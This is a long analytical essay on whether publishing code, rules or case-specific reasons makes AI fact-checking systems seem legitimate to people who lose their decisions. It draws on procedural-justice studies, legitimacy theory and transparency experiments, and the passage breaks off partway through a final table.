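# Does transparency make AI judges of truth seem legitimate?

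## What would it mean for an AI judge of truth to be seen as legitimate?

Large online platforms use artificial intelligence to help judge whether claims are true. Software scans posts and flags some for warning labels or removal, chatbots answer users who ask whether a claim is true, and other AI systems draft corrections that people then approve or reject. These are all *AI adjudicators*, meaning AI systems whose output decides, or helps decide, whether a platform or its users treat a claim as false or misleading. Some operators publish the code, data or rules behind their systems, partly in the hope that people will accept a judge whose workings they can inspect.

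That hope is hardest to fulfil in a *contested public*, a population that divides, usually by party, over what is true and who may judge it. The United States is one. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) recount in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* how Republican lawmakers in Florida and Texas tried to stop technology companies from moderating political candidates' posts. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its American partnership with outside fact-checkers, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained of "too much censorship". Other critics attack the same companies for leaving up too much misinformation. A label on a political post can therefore start an argument about the labeller as well as the claim.

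### One post and three adjudicators

Suppose that a week after a state election, a user posts a photograph of a spreadsheet and writes that one county counted 300 mail ballots from dead people. The county clerk replies that the voters died after they mailed their ballots, and that state law allows the county to count those ballots. Most Republicans in the county think the post exposes something real, while most Democrats there think it is misleading.

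On a platform that relies on a classifier, no person reviews the post. The classifier is a program trained on thousands of posts that human reviewers labelled. It gives the new post a score, say 0.91 out of 1, and if the score passes a threshold that the company chose, the platform labels the post, shows it to fewer people or takes it down. Most major technology companies run proprietary algorithms of this kind, according to Martel and colleagues. Facebook also matches images and claims across posts, so a verdict on one copy of the spreadsheet can be applied to the others, and classifiers help choose which posts go to human fact-checkers. The user who posted the spreadsheet may see a one-line label with no reasons.

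A chatbot judges a claim when a reader asks it to. On X, users do this publicly by tagging the platform's chatbot, Grok, under a post and asking whether the post is true. Grok might reply that the ballots are real but the voters died later, which the post leaves out. Nothing happens to the post itself, and another reader who words the question differently may get a different answer.

The third kind of adjudicator works inside *Community Notes*, X's system in which contributors write and rate corrections and an open algorithm chooses which to show. Since 2025, X has let automated accounts take part. An *AI note writer* drafts a correction with a link to the county's statement, and human contributors rate it. The algorithm is a *bridging algorithm*, meaning that it rewards approval from people who usually disagree with each other. The AI writes the draft, but the human ratings and the published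 algorithm determine whether ordinary users see it.

### Justified authority and accepted authority

Calling an AI judge of truth legitimate could mean two different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a normative concept, on which legitimate power meets some standard of justification, from a descriptive one that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. In Weber's sense, an authority is legitimate when the people under it believe in it, whether or not they are right to.

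The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a normative test that carries over fairly easily to judges of fact. He argues that an authority is justified if people who follow its directives comply better with the reasons that already apply to them than they would by working things out alone. Everyone in the county has reason to believe what actually happened to the ballots. An AI adjudicator would pass a version of Raz's test if readers who deferred to it ended up with more accurate beliefs than readers who did their own research, so whether it passes depends on its track record.

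In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Lazar (2022) asks for more than a good record. Lazar argues that private companies and state agencies increasingly govern people through computational systems, and that governing power must meet a publicity requirement: reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), this view would require operators to reveal the decision rules and demonstrate that the training data is appropriate evidence, that the process is robust, and that the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons. They would owe this to the whole community, including people who never posted anything about ballots.

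*Perceived legitimacy*, the descriptive concept, is people's acceptance that a body has the right to decide, even when they dislike the decision. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* that it matters in practice because even a perfect moderation process will not help a platform whose users reject its authority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise treats legitimacy as "an audience-side phenomenon" and separates it from alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely.

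An authority can be justified without being accepted, or the reverse. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes than any human panel might still have no one's consent, and people may accept an authority for reasons that have little to do with its merits. In *Losing, but Accepting*, Gibson, Lodge and Woodson (2014) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about a Supreme Court ruling they disliked. Some respondents first saw symbols of judicial authority, such as the robe, the gavel and the temple-like courthouse, which carry no information about whether a ruling is sound. Among people who knew little about the Court, the symbols strengthened the link between support for the institution and willingness to live with the ruling.

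Some theorists find Weber's concept too thin for this reason. David Beetham, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that a power relationship is legitimate because it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the standards of the people under it. The objection has some force when the public is divided, because the two parties may hold different standards for who is fit to judge, and a survey that records only acceptance will miss that difference. Still, Lazar's case for openness would hold even if publication changed nobody's attitude. Only data about people can settle whether publication changes attitudes.

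### The test is the person who disagrees

Suppose the platform labels the ballot post "misleading", and a Democrat in the county says the label is fine. This is weak evidence of perceived legitimacy, because it may show only *outcome agreement*, meaning that the person agrees with this particular decision. An answer from a Republican neighbour who thinks the label is wrong would be more informative.

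The political scientist James Gibson, who studies public support for courts, defines legitimate institutions as those "recognized as appropriate decision-making bodies even when one ...", a wording that Martel and colleagues adopt for content moderation. Gibson's slogan is that legitimacy is for losers, since winners ordinarily accept decisions they like. Losers also pay closer attention to how a judge reasons. Gibson and colleagues cite Simon and Scurich (2011), who found that the type of reasoning behind a judge's decision mattered to participants who disagreed with the decision but not to those who agreed. Either party can be the loser. If the classifier had left the ballot post alone, the Democrats would have been the ones whose acceptance was worth measuring.

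Three reactions by the Republican neighbour are easy to confuse:

- The neighbour reads the label, looks up the county's statement and stops believing the post. The verdict has persuaded.
- The neighbour comes to regard the system as honest and competent in general. That is trust in the source.
- The neighbour goes on believing the post, thinks the system got it wrong, and still grants that the decision was the system's to make. Only this is acceptance of its right to decide.

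Court researchers faced the same confusion. Gibson and colleagues describe two bodies of work, one on whether rulings change people's minds about an issue and another on whether people acquiesce to rulings they still oppose.

This kind of acceptance draws on attitudes toward the institution that people held before the decision. Davis and Hitt (2026), in *Supremely Polarizing*, set out the political scientist David Easton's standard distinction between two kinds of support. *Specific support* is approval of an institution's performance, including its particular decisions. *Diffuse support* is durable loyalty to the institution itself, which they compare to the loyalty of sports fans through losing seasons. The two are only loosely related, and many people back a court whose record they dislike. *Legitimacy Is for Losers* (Gibson, 2015) reports an average correlation of .33 between them across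 a set of high courts worldwide, so one accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other.

Diffuse support can fall, however. Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, tracked the share of Americans who gave no supportive answer to any of three questions about the Supreme Court as an institution. It averaged about 30% in three surveys in 2020 and 2021. In July 2022, just after the *Dobbs* ruling ended the constitutional right to abortion, it was 45%. It was still 40.7% in February 2023, and the drop since July was not statistically significant. Davis and Hitt find that Republicans now consistently show more diffuse support for the Court than Democrats do. They attribute this to the cumulative effect of decisions, arguing that disappointment fades when a court's decisions help each party some of the time but becomes doubt about the institution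 when one side keeps losing.

An AI judge probably starts in a worse position than a court. People don't grow up learning to trust it in civics lessons, and it can issue more verdicts in a day than the Supreme Court does in a century, so a tally of which party its verdicts favor can build up quickly.

Pan and colleagues measured the perceived legitimacy of moderators with five questions, adapted mostly from Gibson's surveys about courts. Martel and colleagues reused them, but also told respondents to imagine that the decision-maker had reached a decision they disagreed with. The questions ask whether the respondent is satisfied with how the body handles the decision, trusts it, thinks it can be fair and impartial, wants platforms to use it, and thinks it "should be the authority" on such decisions. Only the last two come close to the right to decide. Both teams combined all five answers into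 one score, so a rise in the score could come entirely from trust. The answers do tend to move together. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.92 in the 2022 study and between 0.81 and 0.85 in the 2025 one. Pan and colleagues also analysed each question separately and found results in line with the combined score. This supports using the score to compare kinds of moderator, but publishing code might not change trust and belief in the right to decide by the same amount.

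The concept of legitimacy fits some of the three adjudicators better than others. A classifier that removes posts resembles a court because it imposes an outcome, although Martel and colleagues warn against equating the legitimacy of a private company's moderation with that of government control of speech. A chatbot imposes nothing, so survey respondents might reasonably be puzzled if asked whether it has the right to decide. The nearest equivalent is to ask them whether its answer should settle an argument, or whether a platform may display that answer next to the post.

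### What an operator can publish

Two forms of transparency matter here. *Accessibility* means that code, model, data or rules are open to inspection. *Explainability* means that the affected person receives understandable reasons for a decision. Experiments on automated decisions have measured the two separately, including a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues, listed in FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies under *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. *Transparency of What?* divides transparency further, into openness about a system's use, its data, its model and its individual decisions. The last of these is close to explainability.

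An operator who wanted to be open about the ballot post could publish seven things.

| Item | What it would contain in the ballot case | Form | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The definition of "misleading", and whether it covers a true statement that leaves out context | Accessibility | Anyone willing to read them, including the user who posted |
| Code | The program that turns a score into a label, with its threshold | Accessibility | Programmers |
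| Weights | The model's trained parameters | Accessibility | Researchers with the skill and computers to run the post through the model again |
| Training data | Earlier posts about elections, with the labels that reviewers gave them | Accessibility | Researchers and campaign groups looking for a slant |
| Log of decisions | Each post the system judged, with verdict and date | Accessibility | Journalists, academics and party staff, who can count verdicts by side |
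| Reasons for each case | "The voters died after mailing their ballots", with a link to the county's statement | Explainability | The user who posted, and every reader |
| Error rates | The share of accurate posts that the system wrongly flagged, and of misleading posts that it missed | Accessibility | Anyone can read them, and few can check them |

An operator who publishes the weights has released an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Error rates are hard to classify in this scheme. They belong under accessibility because they describe the whole system and give no reasons for any one verdict, but *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023), a review of research on algorithmic transparency, treats evaluations as a separate category from explanations and from disclosures such as source code.

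Six of the seven items fall under accessibility, and the Republican neighbour can make direct use of very few of them. CNTI's *Enhancing Algorithmic Transparency* points out that open-sourcing a system is not enough for people to understand it. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) puts it more bluntly in its subtitle, "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience". If published code helps most people at all, it does so through someone they trust who examines it and reports back. Where the public is divided, each side may trust a different person.

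The neighbour can read the reasons directly. But a chatbot can write a fluent justification for a wrong verdict, and the justification need not match the computation that produced the verdict. To check whether it does, an outsider would want the weights or a log.

The log and the error rates don't settle the original dispute. The log might show that the system labels twice as many Republican posts as Democratic ones. That could reflect either a biased judge or a difference in what the two sides post. An error rate would distinguish the two, but to calculate it someone must first decide which posts were misleading, including the ballot post.

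A system can also be only partly open. The scoring code of Community Notes is public, but the model behind an AI note writer may be proprietary. It therefore matters whether a published item shows how corrections are drafted, how they are chosen for display, or what makes a post eligible for correction.

### The question as an experiment

To test directly whether publishing these things raises acceptance among the people who lose, researchers could first ask people in the county what they think of the ballot post. They would then show each person a randomly chosen verdict from the same adjudicator, so that some people on each side lose. They would also randomly assign each person to learn that the rules are public, get a link to the code, read a reason for the verdict, or get none of these. Afterwards they would ask separately whether each person believes the post, trusts the system and accepts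 its right to decide.

Among people the judge ruled against, the comparison that matters is between those who received the disclosure and those who did not, within each party. A rise in perceived legitimacy among people the judge ruled for would show little. A rise among Democrats alone would leave the public as divided over the judge as before, or more so.

The order of the questions matters too, because a good reason will persuade some losers that the verdict was right. If researchers sorted people into winners and losers only after showing them the reason, they would count the persuaded losers as winners, and the remaining losers would be unusually stubborn. Sorting people by what they believed beforehand avoids this.

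Such a test could also show why a disclosure worked. People might accept the verdict because they, or someone they rely on, examined the rules and found them fair. Or they might take the statement that the code is public as a sign of fairness, like a judge's robe, without anyone examining the code. In that case, an operator could earn the same acceptance by publishing useless files. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to tell some participants only that the system is open and let others look inside. A single session would capture a reaction to one verdict, which is closer to specific support. To find out whether openness builds a reservoir of support that survives repeated losses, researchers would have to follow the same people through many verdicts.

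## Do fair procedures make people accept decisions they dislike?

Publishing a moderation system's code does not change its decision about the ballot post, so publication can win over the people who lost only by changing how they see the process behind that decision. Psychologists call the perceived fairness of how an authority reached a decision, as distinct from the result, *procedural justice*. In experiments on public controversies, a fair procedure makes people think better of the process but rarely makes them much more willing to accept the result. This is weaker than the claim many psychologists have made since the 1970s, that people who consider a procedure fair will put up with results they dislike.

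### Control over the evidence

The research began with the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who published the book *Procedural Justice* in 1975 and a broader article, "A Theory of Procedure", in 1978. *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020) places the article in the context of the debate over a "science court", a proposed panel of experts that would rule on disputed scientific facts and keep politics out of them. President Ford's administration formed a task force on the idea. At a public hearing in Leesburg, Virginia, in the fall of 1976, critics doubted that anyone could separate the facts from questions of politics and morality, and the plan lapsed under President Carter. An AI adjudicator resembles the science court in some ways, with a model in place of the panel.

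Thibaut and Walker distinguished procedures by how they divide control. *Decision control* is the power to dictate the outcome, and *process control* is the power to find and select the evidence used to decide it. In an American trial, the judge or jury holds decision control, but the two sides investigate the facts and choose what to present. In the inquisitorial procedure typical of continental Europe, the tribunal holds both kinds of control and hears from the parties when it wants to. Thibaut and Walker found that people generally preferred the American arrangement, even when the outcome of the case was the same. Familiarity may explain some of this, since Sevier cites a later study in which Dutch participants preferred the inquisitorial procedure. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, working in the same research program, argued in *Procedure* that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures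 only by considering how the participants perceive them.

Thibaut and Walker argued that people value having a say because it gives them a better chance of influencing the result. People who present their own evidence can show the case from their side, with its particulars and context.

The adversarial procedure also loses some accuracy. In 1973 Lind, Thibaut and Walker had participants gather facts for a court, either as an advocate for one client or as a neutral investigator. The advocates passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while the investigators passed on favorable and unfavorable facts at nearly the same rate. But Thibaut's group also found that the outcomes of similar earlier cases swayed people judging under the inquisitorial procedure but not those judging under the adversarial one. A classifier is vulnerable to the same error because it learns from past verdicts.

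The 1978 theory therefore matched procedures to disputes. Thibaut and Walker recommended an inquisitorial body when everyone gains from the right answer, as scientists ideally do, and party control of the evidence when any answer favors one side at the other's expense, as in a lawsuit. The ballot post has features of both kinds of dispute. Whether the voters were alive when they mailed their ballots is a question of fact, but a "misleading" label helps one party in the county and hurts the other. For the rare mixed case, Thibaut and Walker proposed two stages, with one procedure for the facts and another for the competing interests.

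Sevier tested the theory on members of the public in three experiments. Participants saw a whodunit murder case as mostly about truth, and cases about judging someone's conduct as mostly about justice. They associated inquisitorial procedure with accuracy, and they were more willing to treat a tribunal as legitimate when its procedure suited the dispute. If the same pattern holds on social media, people who see the ballot post as a question of fact may not mind a judge that takes no evidence from them, but those who see it as a fight between the parties probably will.

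### Standing in the group

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, in their 1988 book *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*, gave a different reason why procedures matter. On their account, people read their standing in a group from the way its authorities treat them, and they care about that standing apart from anything they hope to win. Research in this tradition usually names four elements of a fair procedure:

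- **Voice** is the chance to put one's own side of the matter. The user who posted the spreadsheet could answer the county clerk before the label went up.
- **Neutrality** means applying the same rules to everyone without bias. A Democratic post that left out the same sort of context would get the same label.
- **Respect** means treating people as members of the community whose concerns count. The notice would not address the user as a liar.
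- **Trustworthy motives** are present when people believe the authority is trying to be fair. Users would think that the platform wants accurate information about elections, and is not just placating whichever party holds power.

The law professor Tracey Meares says that people who feel all four elements are present are more likely to believe that government has the right to dictate how they behave, according to a summary of an interview with her by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver.

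Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the practical explanation of voice against the social one in a 1990 experiment. An experimenter set students a target for a work task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke, even though their opinions could not change the target. A feeling of control accounted for only part of the effect of voice, so both explanations seem to be partly right.

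### Procedure against outcome

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) reports 28 experiments on how people respond to collective decisions when some of them wanted the opposite outcome. The experiments took place in Sweden, most of them with high school students. In one type, participants said whether they favored a policy, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, and then read that a referendum, elected politicians or expert officials had decided for or against it. In the other type, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to go either to Doctors Without Borders or to a class celebration, and varied how each class reached its decision. Participants then rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to "accept and comply with the decision".

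The analysis splits each influence on acceptance into steps. A better procedure raises perceived fairness by A, and each one-unit increase in perceived fairness is associated with an increase of B in acceptance, so the procedure's effect through fairness is A × B. Getting the outcome one wanted raises perceived fairness by C and also raises acceptance directly by D, so its total effect is C × B + D.

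In an experiment with 312 adults on a ban on religious symbols, holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to experts raised perceived fairness by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perceived fairness predicted acceptance of the decision with a coefficient of 0.378, so the referendum raised acceptance by 0.108 through fairness. Its effect apart from fairness was −0.011, for a total of 0.097. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.397, about four times as much, of which 0.074 came through perceived fairness (0.196 × 0.378) and 0.323 was direct.

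| Improvement in the procedure | Participants | Effect of the procedure on acceptance | Effect of getting the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A referendum, not expert officials, decides on religious symbols | 312 adults | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Students may discuss the options before an expert allots the class money | 118 students | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.177 |
| Organizers leave a class vote alone and do not interfere for one side | 210 students | 0.135 | 0.249 |
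| A referendum, not the local council, decides on a ban on begging | 1,001 adults, randomly sampled | 0.024 (not significant) | 0.416 |

In the 27 main experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues, getting the preferred outcome significantly raised acceptance every time, while a better procedure did so in seven. Six of those seven compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or representatives, and platforms can't hold a vote on every post. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome effect as about twice as strong as the procedural one, but this understates their results. The outcome effect was more than twice as large in all but one experiment.

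Twelve experiments changed a detail within a procedure, such as voice, secret ballots, the tone of the debate or the turnout. Only neutrality had a significant total effect on acceptance. In the biased version of that experiment, the organizers made the class vote again after the organizers' favored option lost, so the students saw the bias happen. The result is therefore better evidence that visible bias reduces acceptance than that advertising neutrality increases it. When an expert allotted the money, giving students a voice raised perceived fairness by 0.166, as Lind and Tyler would predict, but it did not make them more willing to accept the decision.

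Willingness to comply with a decision is close to perceived legitimacy, but not the same. Someone might resist a ban on begging and still grant that the council had the right to pass it. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) cite research in which people's satisfaction with a decision depended more on the outcome than on the procedure, while their view of the institution behind it depended more on the procedure. Their review found that the procedure matters most to people who get a bad outcome. Esaiasson and colleagues allow that fair arrangements may build trust in an authority over the long run, although their experiments measured reactions to one decision at a time. So open code might still help an AI adjudicator build diffuse support over years, unless its verdicts keep going against the same side.

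### Judging the procedure by its result

The Swedish experiments also show why losers' complaints about procedure are hard to interpret. In 25 of the 27, people who got the outcome they wanted rated the same procedure as significantly fairer than people who did not. In the national sample, getting the preferred outcome raised perceived fairness by 0.258, while holding a referendum raised it by 0.123. A neighbor who calls the classifier rigged may sincerely believe they object to the procedure, but might have found nothing wrong with it had the label gone the other way.

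Esaiasson and co-authors found a similar bias in a separate study of how politicians respond to the public. Politicians who listened to citizens and explained themselves won more acceptance than those who followed majority opinion, provided that citizens believed the politicians had paid attention. Citizens who lost on the policy found that hard to believe. Written reasons could meet the same resistance from people who lose a moderation decision.

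In a 2022 study of content moderation, Pan and colleagues told American Facebook users that contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries had made particular decisions. Whether users agreed with a decision affected their ratings of legitimacy more than which process had produced it. Martel and colleagues asked people in a 2025 survey to imagine disagreeing with the decision, which keeps approval from people who liked the outcome out of the ratings, although people probably mind an imagined loss less than a real one.

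Outcomes may matter most in the disputes that divide the public. Esaiasson and colleagues cite Linda Skitka and co-authors, who argue that procedural fairness matters little to people with a strong moral conviction about the result. They also cite survey experiments by Earle and Siegrist in Switzerland and the United States, in which the procedure made no difference when the issue was important to the people affected. Many voters would consider the integrity of an election such an issue.

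### The argument over policing

Much of the practical influence of procedural justice has been on policing. Tyler et al. (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing*, argue that decades of relying mainly on sanctions had not solved the problem of public trust, and that a model based on legitimacy has clear strengths. A presidential task force on policing took a similar view that year.

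The supporting surveys show that people who think the police treat citizens fairly also tend to regard the police as legitimate and to say they obey the law. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep objected in 2017 that these associations do not show that better treatment causes either. Trinkner et al. (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, explain how the causation could run the other way. People who already regard the police as legitimate may see their conduct as fairer, and law-abiding people may be inclined to see the police as both fair and legitimate.

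Tyler replied the same year that experiments and other causal studies from several fields were strong enough for reforms to go ahead. Some later work supports his view. In a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Posch used a randomized trial in Scotland and further experiments on people recruited online, and concluded that the causal evidence confirms the central role of procedural justice.

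Nagin and Telep (2020) argue in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* that people's views of the police come from a lifetime of historical, cultural, community and family influences, which one or a few encounters will hardly change. They say Tyler mistook this deeper objection for a methodological complaint about missing randomized trials. They find encouraging evidence that training can change officers' attitudes, and that community policing with elements of procedural justice can improve how citizens see the police. They also value fair treatment for its own sake, but still doubt that it reduces crime.

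Obeying the criminal law is very different from accepting a content label, so we can infer little about AI adjudicators from the doubt about crime. The argument about lifetime influences applies better. A Republican in the county has spent years forming opinions about the platform, its owner and the press, and a link to published code is a small influence by comparison.

Reversed causation may also affect part of the Swedish work. Esaiasson and colleagues could randomly assign procedures, but not how fair people thought they were. The strong link between perceived fairness and acceptance, the B in their model, could therefore arise partly because accepting a decision makes people see the procedure as fairer. The researchers acknowledge that assuming a one-way effect is probably too simple.

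### What a published model could supply

Of the four elements, publication could most plausibly supply neutrality. An outsider with the model's weights can change only the party that the ballot post accuses, run the model again and see whether the score changes. But the same test can also expose bias, and visible bias lowered acceptance in the Swedish classes, so an operator who publishes a slanted model may end up worse off than one who publishes nothing.

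Research on algorithms often uses a narrower idea of a fair procedure. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 39 studies, found that some computer scientists define procedural fairness by which sensitive facts about a person a system considers. Social scientists usually include whether decisions are consistent and whether anyone can revoke them. Publishing a model can show which sensitive facts it uses and help people check its consistency, but publishing it doesn't make its decisions revocable. The review treats transparency separately, as informational fairness, which is close to explainability.

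Publishing a classifier's code or rules gives no voice to the user who posted the spreadsheet. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, the classifier is an inquisitorial judge, and its operator keeps control of both the process and the decision even when people can watch. Users may be able to comment on the published code or rules, but commenting on a threshold doesn't give them a hearing about the ballots. The 1990 experiment suggests that even a hearing after the decision would make the procedure seem fairer, and an operator could offer one while keeping all its code secret. Community Notes comes closer to sharing process control, because contributors choose the evidence for notes and rate them, and they would do so even if X had never published the algorithm.

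Respect concerns how an authority treats a particular person, whereas published code is the same for everyone. A considerate notice or a courteous chatbot might convey respect whether or not the model behind it is public. Starke and colleagues note that researchers on algorithms have also redefined interpersonal fairness as whether a system limits its use of protected data and preserves privacy. An open model could partly demonstrate this kind of fairness, but Lind and Tyler meant something different by respect.

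It is hardest to predict how transparency will affect users' trust in the platform's motives. Published code shows which threshold the platform chose but not why. Still, publishing it exposes the operator to embarrassment, so users who are undecided about the company may take openness as a sign of good faith, while those who already distrust it may see it as public relations.

Good faith is also easy to imitate. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword, and Esaiasson and colleagues quote his warning that the wish for it leaves people "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". *The Limits of Procedural Justice* adds that police reforms that play down the coercive side of the job may obscure more urgent questions about when officers should use their authority. A platform could similarly publish all of its classifier's code and never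 discuss whether a program should rule on claims about elections.

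## Does publishing how an algorithm works make its decisions seem fairer?

In most experiments, publishing an algorithm's code or rules does little to make its decisions seem fairer. Explaining the particular decision does more. The evidence comes mainly from scenarios about visas, daycare places, loans and work credentials, where the person refused may be angry but rarely disputes the facts. In the oldest experiments, political scientists tested whether openness makes human institutions, rather than algorithms, more acceptable.

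### Open doors and written reasons

A school's decision-makers can let people watch them deliberate (*process transparency*), or they can meet in private and explain their decision afterwards (*rationale transparency*). De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2014) compared the two in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, using vignettes, short written scenarios whose details vary between participants. Participants read that a school would adopt new rules of conduct. Some also read the reasons for the rules, and others read about the deliberations behind them.

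Giving reasons for a decision made people more willing to accept the procedure. Full openness usually did no better than a careful justification of a decision made behind closed doors. It did better only when the deliberation was respectful and rational. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) describe such deliberation, in an earlier version of the paper, *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, as close to an ideal of democratic debate, and probably few real meetings are that good.

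The effect also depends on which agency is being transparent. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019), in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, asked a representative sample of 1,546 Dutch adults about regulators that had to choose between imposing a sanction and showing leniency. Some participants got only general information about the agency. Others learned what it had decided, and some of these also learned how or why. Learning about the decision raised trust in the education and health care inspectorates but not in the financial markets authority. Explaining the reasons raised trust more than other kinds of transparency only for the education inspectorate.

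Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues expected giving reasons to help because people who oppose a conclusion look hard at the arguments for it, so a clear rationale might overcome their skepticism. The same scrutiny could hurt an authority whose reasons look weak. They also cite earlier experiments in which openness lowered legitimacy, especially when the topic was contested. Jenny de Fine Licht's 2014 dissertation, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, reports five experiments showing that openness could raise perceived legitimacy but could lower it when a decision touched on life and death. Simple justifications could work as well as, or better than, more demanding kinds of openness.

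Publishing an algorithm's code, or making it accessible in other ways, is the closest its operator can come to opening meetings to the public. Explainability is the closest equivalent to a written justification.

### The code or the reason

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested the two forms separately, using two scenarios about automated government decisions. In one, the authorities refuse a visa application, a decision that leaves officials little discretion. In the other, they suspect someone of welfare fraud, a decision that leaves officials much more discretion. He varied whether the algorithm was accessible and whether the person received an explanation, then measured how trustworthy participants found the algorithm and the human decision-maker.

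Explainability raised trust more than accessibility did, and some of the benefit extended to the human decision-maker, but the effects were not robust across the two scenarios. Grimmelikhuijsen concluded that accessibility alone is not enough to maintain citizens' trust. The fraud scenario is probably the better guide to content moderation, because deciding whether a claim is misleading takes more judgment than checking whether a visa document is missing.

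Fang and co-authors repeated the study in China in 2025, and FORRT records the outcome as mixed. Explanations raised trust again, but so did accessibility. The difference could come from Dutch and Chinese attitudes to government, or from something more ordinary such as the sample. One replication isn't enough to tell which, but it does show that the weak result for accessibility in 2023 doesn't always hold.

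The clearest measurements of how each kind of disclosure affects perceived fairness come from Germany. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) recruited 4,250 adults matched to the German population by age, gender and education. Every participant read about three applicants: an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move from a reception center in Cologne to one in Hamburg, near his sister; a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place close to home; and a business psychology graduate who applied for a master's program in psychology. Participants then saw the official letter sent to each applicant, which for half of them was signed by a human and for the other half stated that the decision was fully automated.

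The letters also differed in the reasons they contained. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the office had treated the applicant, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows the increase in that average compared with a letter with no reasons.

| What the letter added | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| An assurance that the office followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
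| The general criteria for such decisions | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria, and what change would have led to a different result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria, and why this application led to this result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Stating the actual criteria, as in the second row, is close to publishing the rules. When the decision was automated, this gained only 0.18 points more than a sentence with no content. Applying the criteria to the applicant's own case gained a further 0.6 to 0.7 points. The two kinds of case-specific reason did not differ significantly.

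Giving reasons also narrowed the gap between ratings of automated and human decisions. Without reasons, participants rated an automated decision 0.58 points lower than the same decision by a human. When the letter explained why the application had led to its result, the difference was 0.17 points.

Publishing the rules sometimes helped less than average. In the university case, the actual admission criteria raised fairness ratings by only 0.17 points, while an empty assurance raised them by 0.51. In the daycare case, the criteria raised ratings twice as much as the assurance. A stated rule may sometimes do worse because, unlike an assurance, it gives readers something to object to. A platform that published its definition of "misleading" would also risk readers objecting to it.

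This study has two limits as evidence about legitimacy. Participants judged letters to other people, so none of them had lost anything. Their ratings of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment also correlated at .88, so people who disliked the decision nearly always disliked the process too. Henning and Langenbach's combined score therefore can't show whether people believed the office decided properly or just agreed with its decision.

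A newer study, *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026), came closer to measuring whether people accept a system's authority. It surveyed nationally representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six algorithmic and AI systems, in finance, health, public services, employment, online commerce and digital media. Everyone read a neutral description of each system, and some descriptions also explained in non-technical terms how the system worked. Participants then reported their beliefs, attitudes and willingness to delegate decisions to the system.

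The explanation modestly raised participants' willingness to delegate, mostly by making them feel warmer toward the system and less by changing what they believed about it. Their privacy worries remained. Willingness to delegate is closer than trust to granting a right to decide, but participants expressed it before the system had made any decisions, and so before any could disappoint them.

### When the algorithm rules against you

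In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) gave participants a decision about themselves. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Amazon gives some workers a "Masters" qualification that opens up better-paid tasks, without revealing exactly how it chooses them. The researchers told 590 American workers that the site was trying out a new algorithm for awarding the qualification, and analyzed the answers of the 579 who passed an attention check.

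Some participants read that the organization had published many aspects of the algorithm on the web, including the features it used, how its makers had optimized it, and accuracy benchmarks. Others read that the organization had published nothing about it. The researchers also varied who had built the algorithm, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. Everyone saw a table of error rates for groups of workers. The rates were nearly equal in one version and differed sharply in the other, for example 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women.

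Each participant then entered a worker ID and was told they had passed or failed. The result was random, as the researchers explained at the end. Participants rated the fairness of the process on six questions, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

Failing lowered the fairness score by 1.04 points, and unequal error rates lowered it by 0.41. Publishing how the algorithm worked had no significant effect (the estimate was −0.15 points, with a standard error of 0.11). The data are hard to reconcile with an average gain of more than about 0.07 points. Together, all the details of how the organization had built and used the algorithm explained less than 1% of the variation in fairness ratings.

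That average conceals a difference. Adding up the coefficients in Wang and colleagues' more detailed model gives the estimated effect of publication for each group of participants:

| | Similar error rates for all groups | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Participant passed | +0.06 | −0.43 |
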